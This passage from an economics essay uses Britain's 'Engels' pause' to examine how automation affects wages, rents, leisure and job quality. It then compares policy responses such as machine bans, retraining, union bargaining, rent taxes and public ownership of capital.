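His second reply is that wages and rents combined still rise, here from 100 to 185. He adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", which is true of society as a whole but not of a tenant. Caselli and Manning acknowledge in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019) that their reassuring result about average wages may change under different assumptions. Assuming a fixed supply of land can overturn it.

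### Britain between 1790 and 1840

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of output growing while pay stood still. According to estimates used in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1800 and 1830 the average real wage did not rise. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers.

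By Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20 to over 40 per cent and the rate of profit doubled. But between 1840 and 1900 the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

Allen explains both periods with one model. New techniques increased the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Capitalists invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for pay to rise along with productivity. The drivers with too few vans were in the same position as the workers of the first period until their firm bought more.

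This history supports Marx on the first half of the century but counts against him on the second, because real pay more than doubled after 1840 while capitalists still owned the factories. A follower of Marx could reply that workers also gained unions, votes and laws on factory hours during those years. In Allen's account, profits paid for the investment that ended the pause in wage growth, so a government that taxed them and spent the money on something else might have prolonged the pause.

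In Allen's data, landlords' share of income slowly declined, so scarce land does not explain the pause in wage growth. This matters for the comparison with AI because people can respond to high profits by building more machines, but they can't make more land when rents are high. A pause caused by scarce land could therefore go on indefinitely, although Britain did eventually gain something like extra land when cheap American grain arrived after 1870.

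Some historians put more weight on food prices in explaining the stagnation of wages. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen suggests that these events may have been incidental, because his model reproduces the stagnation without them. This gives his view some support, but an explanation based on food prices could also fit the same wage figures.

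Economic historians also dispute whether the pause happened. Gregory Clark believes that pay grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would mean that workers gained the most from the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, takes a position between them, concluding that output per worker did grow faster than the purchasing power of earnings, but that labour's share of national income changed little.

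Both halves of that finding can be true because workers didn't buy the same things the country produced. A mill worker's pay could keep up with productivity when measured in cloth but fall behind when measured in bread. The mill owner wouldn't be taking a larger share of the cloth's value, but the worker would be no better fed. If Crafts is right, pay stagnated without a large transfer from workers to capitalists, and ownership of the machines explains less of the stagnation than Engels thought.

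### What wages leave out

Prices matter in the same way today. Real wages are adjusted for cheaper goods, but the adjustment uses average prices, and households buy different things. Suppose a tenant earns $600 a week and spends half on goods and half on rent. Machines halve the price of the goods, while the rent doubles because land has become scarcer. The tenant now needs $750 a week to live the same way. A neighbour who earns the same wage and buys the same goods, but owns a home outright, is $150 a week better off. Official figures also measure free services poorly. Someone who gets good legal advice from a free chatbot is better off, even though neither wages nor prices have changed.

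Leisure can matter as much as income. The ten sorters who owned their machine gave up a fifth of their pay but halved their working time, and many people would gladly do the same. Anyone who looked only at their weekly pay would conclude that they were worse off. The opposite may have happened in Britain. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf found that Engels' pause largely disappears once they account for changes in the length of the working year. If families kept up with economic growth by working more days, they gave up free time to do so.

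Machines can make a job lighter and still make it worse. Marx complained that the factory machine "deprives the work of all interest", and described heat, dust and deafening noise. Bivens and Zipperer give a recent example from an Amazon warehouse, where one robot took away each rack as soon as a worker had filled it and another brought an empty one. They point out that the same robots could do all the heavy lifting at a pace people can stand. The employer decides how to use them, but workers who can easily find another job have more say.

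Work also gives people standing and a sense of being needed. Restrepo fears they would lose that sense, and no dividend from land or machines replaces it. It is hard to know how much weight to put on this. Many retired people are content without an employer who needs them, but most of them can look back on years when they were needed at work.

### What each framing suggests governments should do

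If machines compete with people for work, governments can ban the machines. European governments tried this in the seventeenth century with a loom that let an untrained boy weave many ribbons at once. Marx recounts that Leiden banned it after riots, the Senate of Hamburg had it burned in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. A ban protects the weavers for a time, but everyone else gives up the cheaper ribbons. Ricardo also warned that capital would go abroad, and his warning applies at least as well to software.

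Economists who see technology as helping labour or capital would rather encourage investment and education and wait for wages to rise. Allen's history supports them in the long run, but the wait can last for most of a working life.

The best case for retraining comes from task models, in which people who lose one kind of work can move to another. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* calls for targeted programmes on the grounds that AI will affect some workers much more than others. Weak links strengthen the case, since training people for a scarce task raises output as well as their pay. But people who retrain compete with those who already do that work, and a machine may take it over before the course has paid for itself. Retraining also can't help when there are too few jobs. Bivens and Zipperer recall proposals in the 2010s to stop employers from automatically rejecting the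 long-term unemployed. Anyone helped by such a rule would have got a job that otherwise went to another unemployed person.

Steering technology towards tools that augment people is meant to preserve valuable work in the first place. Gans doubts that anyone can predict which tools will do so. Bivens and Zipperer would rather strengthen the workers in each workplace, because they think national governments have almost no ability to manage how each one uses AI.

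They propose easier union organising, low unemployment and better social insurance, so that losing a job no longer means losing health cover. The main objection to higher negotiated pay is that it makes machines more attractive to employers. In the land example, if a union insisted on the old wage of 0.70, employers would use machines at 0.35 instead. Unions can reduce this danger by bargaining over jobs and technology as well as pay, though this helps little once employers can do without people entirely. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that their argument that automation is excessive doesn't apply when workers and firms settle pay and employment together efficiently. The Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) recommends wider bargaining rights to shape new technology.

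Taxes and transfers could still, in principle, support living standards then. In the land example, a 23 per cent tax on rent, shared equally among the workers, would bring the income of someone without property back to 0.70. It wouldn't reduce output, because the land is there whether or not the government taxes it. A tax on machines could reduce output, because owners can build fewer of them or put them in another country. The larger worry is Brynjolfsson's political one, that the owners could later get the transfers cut.

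Wider ownership of capital would give people an income of their own. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute its returns. Private saving alone probably wouldn't spread ownership far. In the model in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), only capitalists and skilled workers save, and automation increases both growth and inequality. A government that bought shares for everyone else would have to raise the money and pay a price that already reflected the profits investors expected.

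It could also buy assets whose income later falls. In the economy with two complementary tasks, the machines' owners lose income as their machines improve. In the land example, rent rises fivefold while each machine earns less as owners add more. A public fund could spread its risk by holding land, chips and power stations, but citizens would rely on politicians to run it well and not to spend it.
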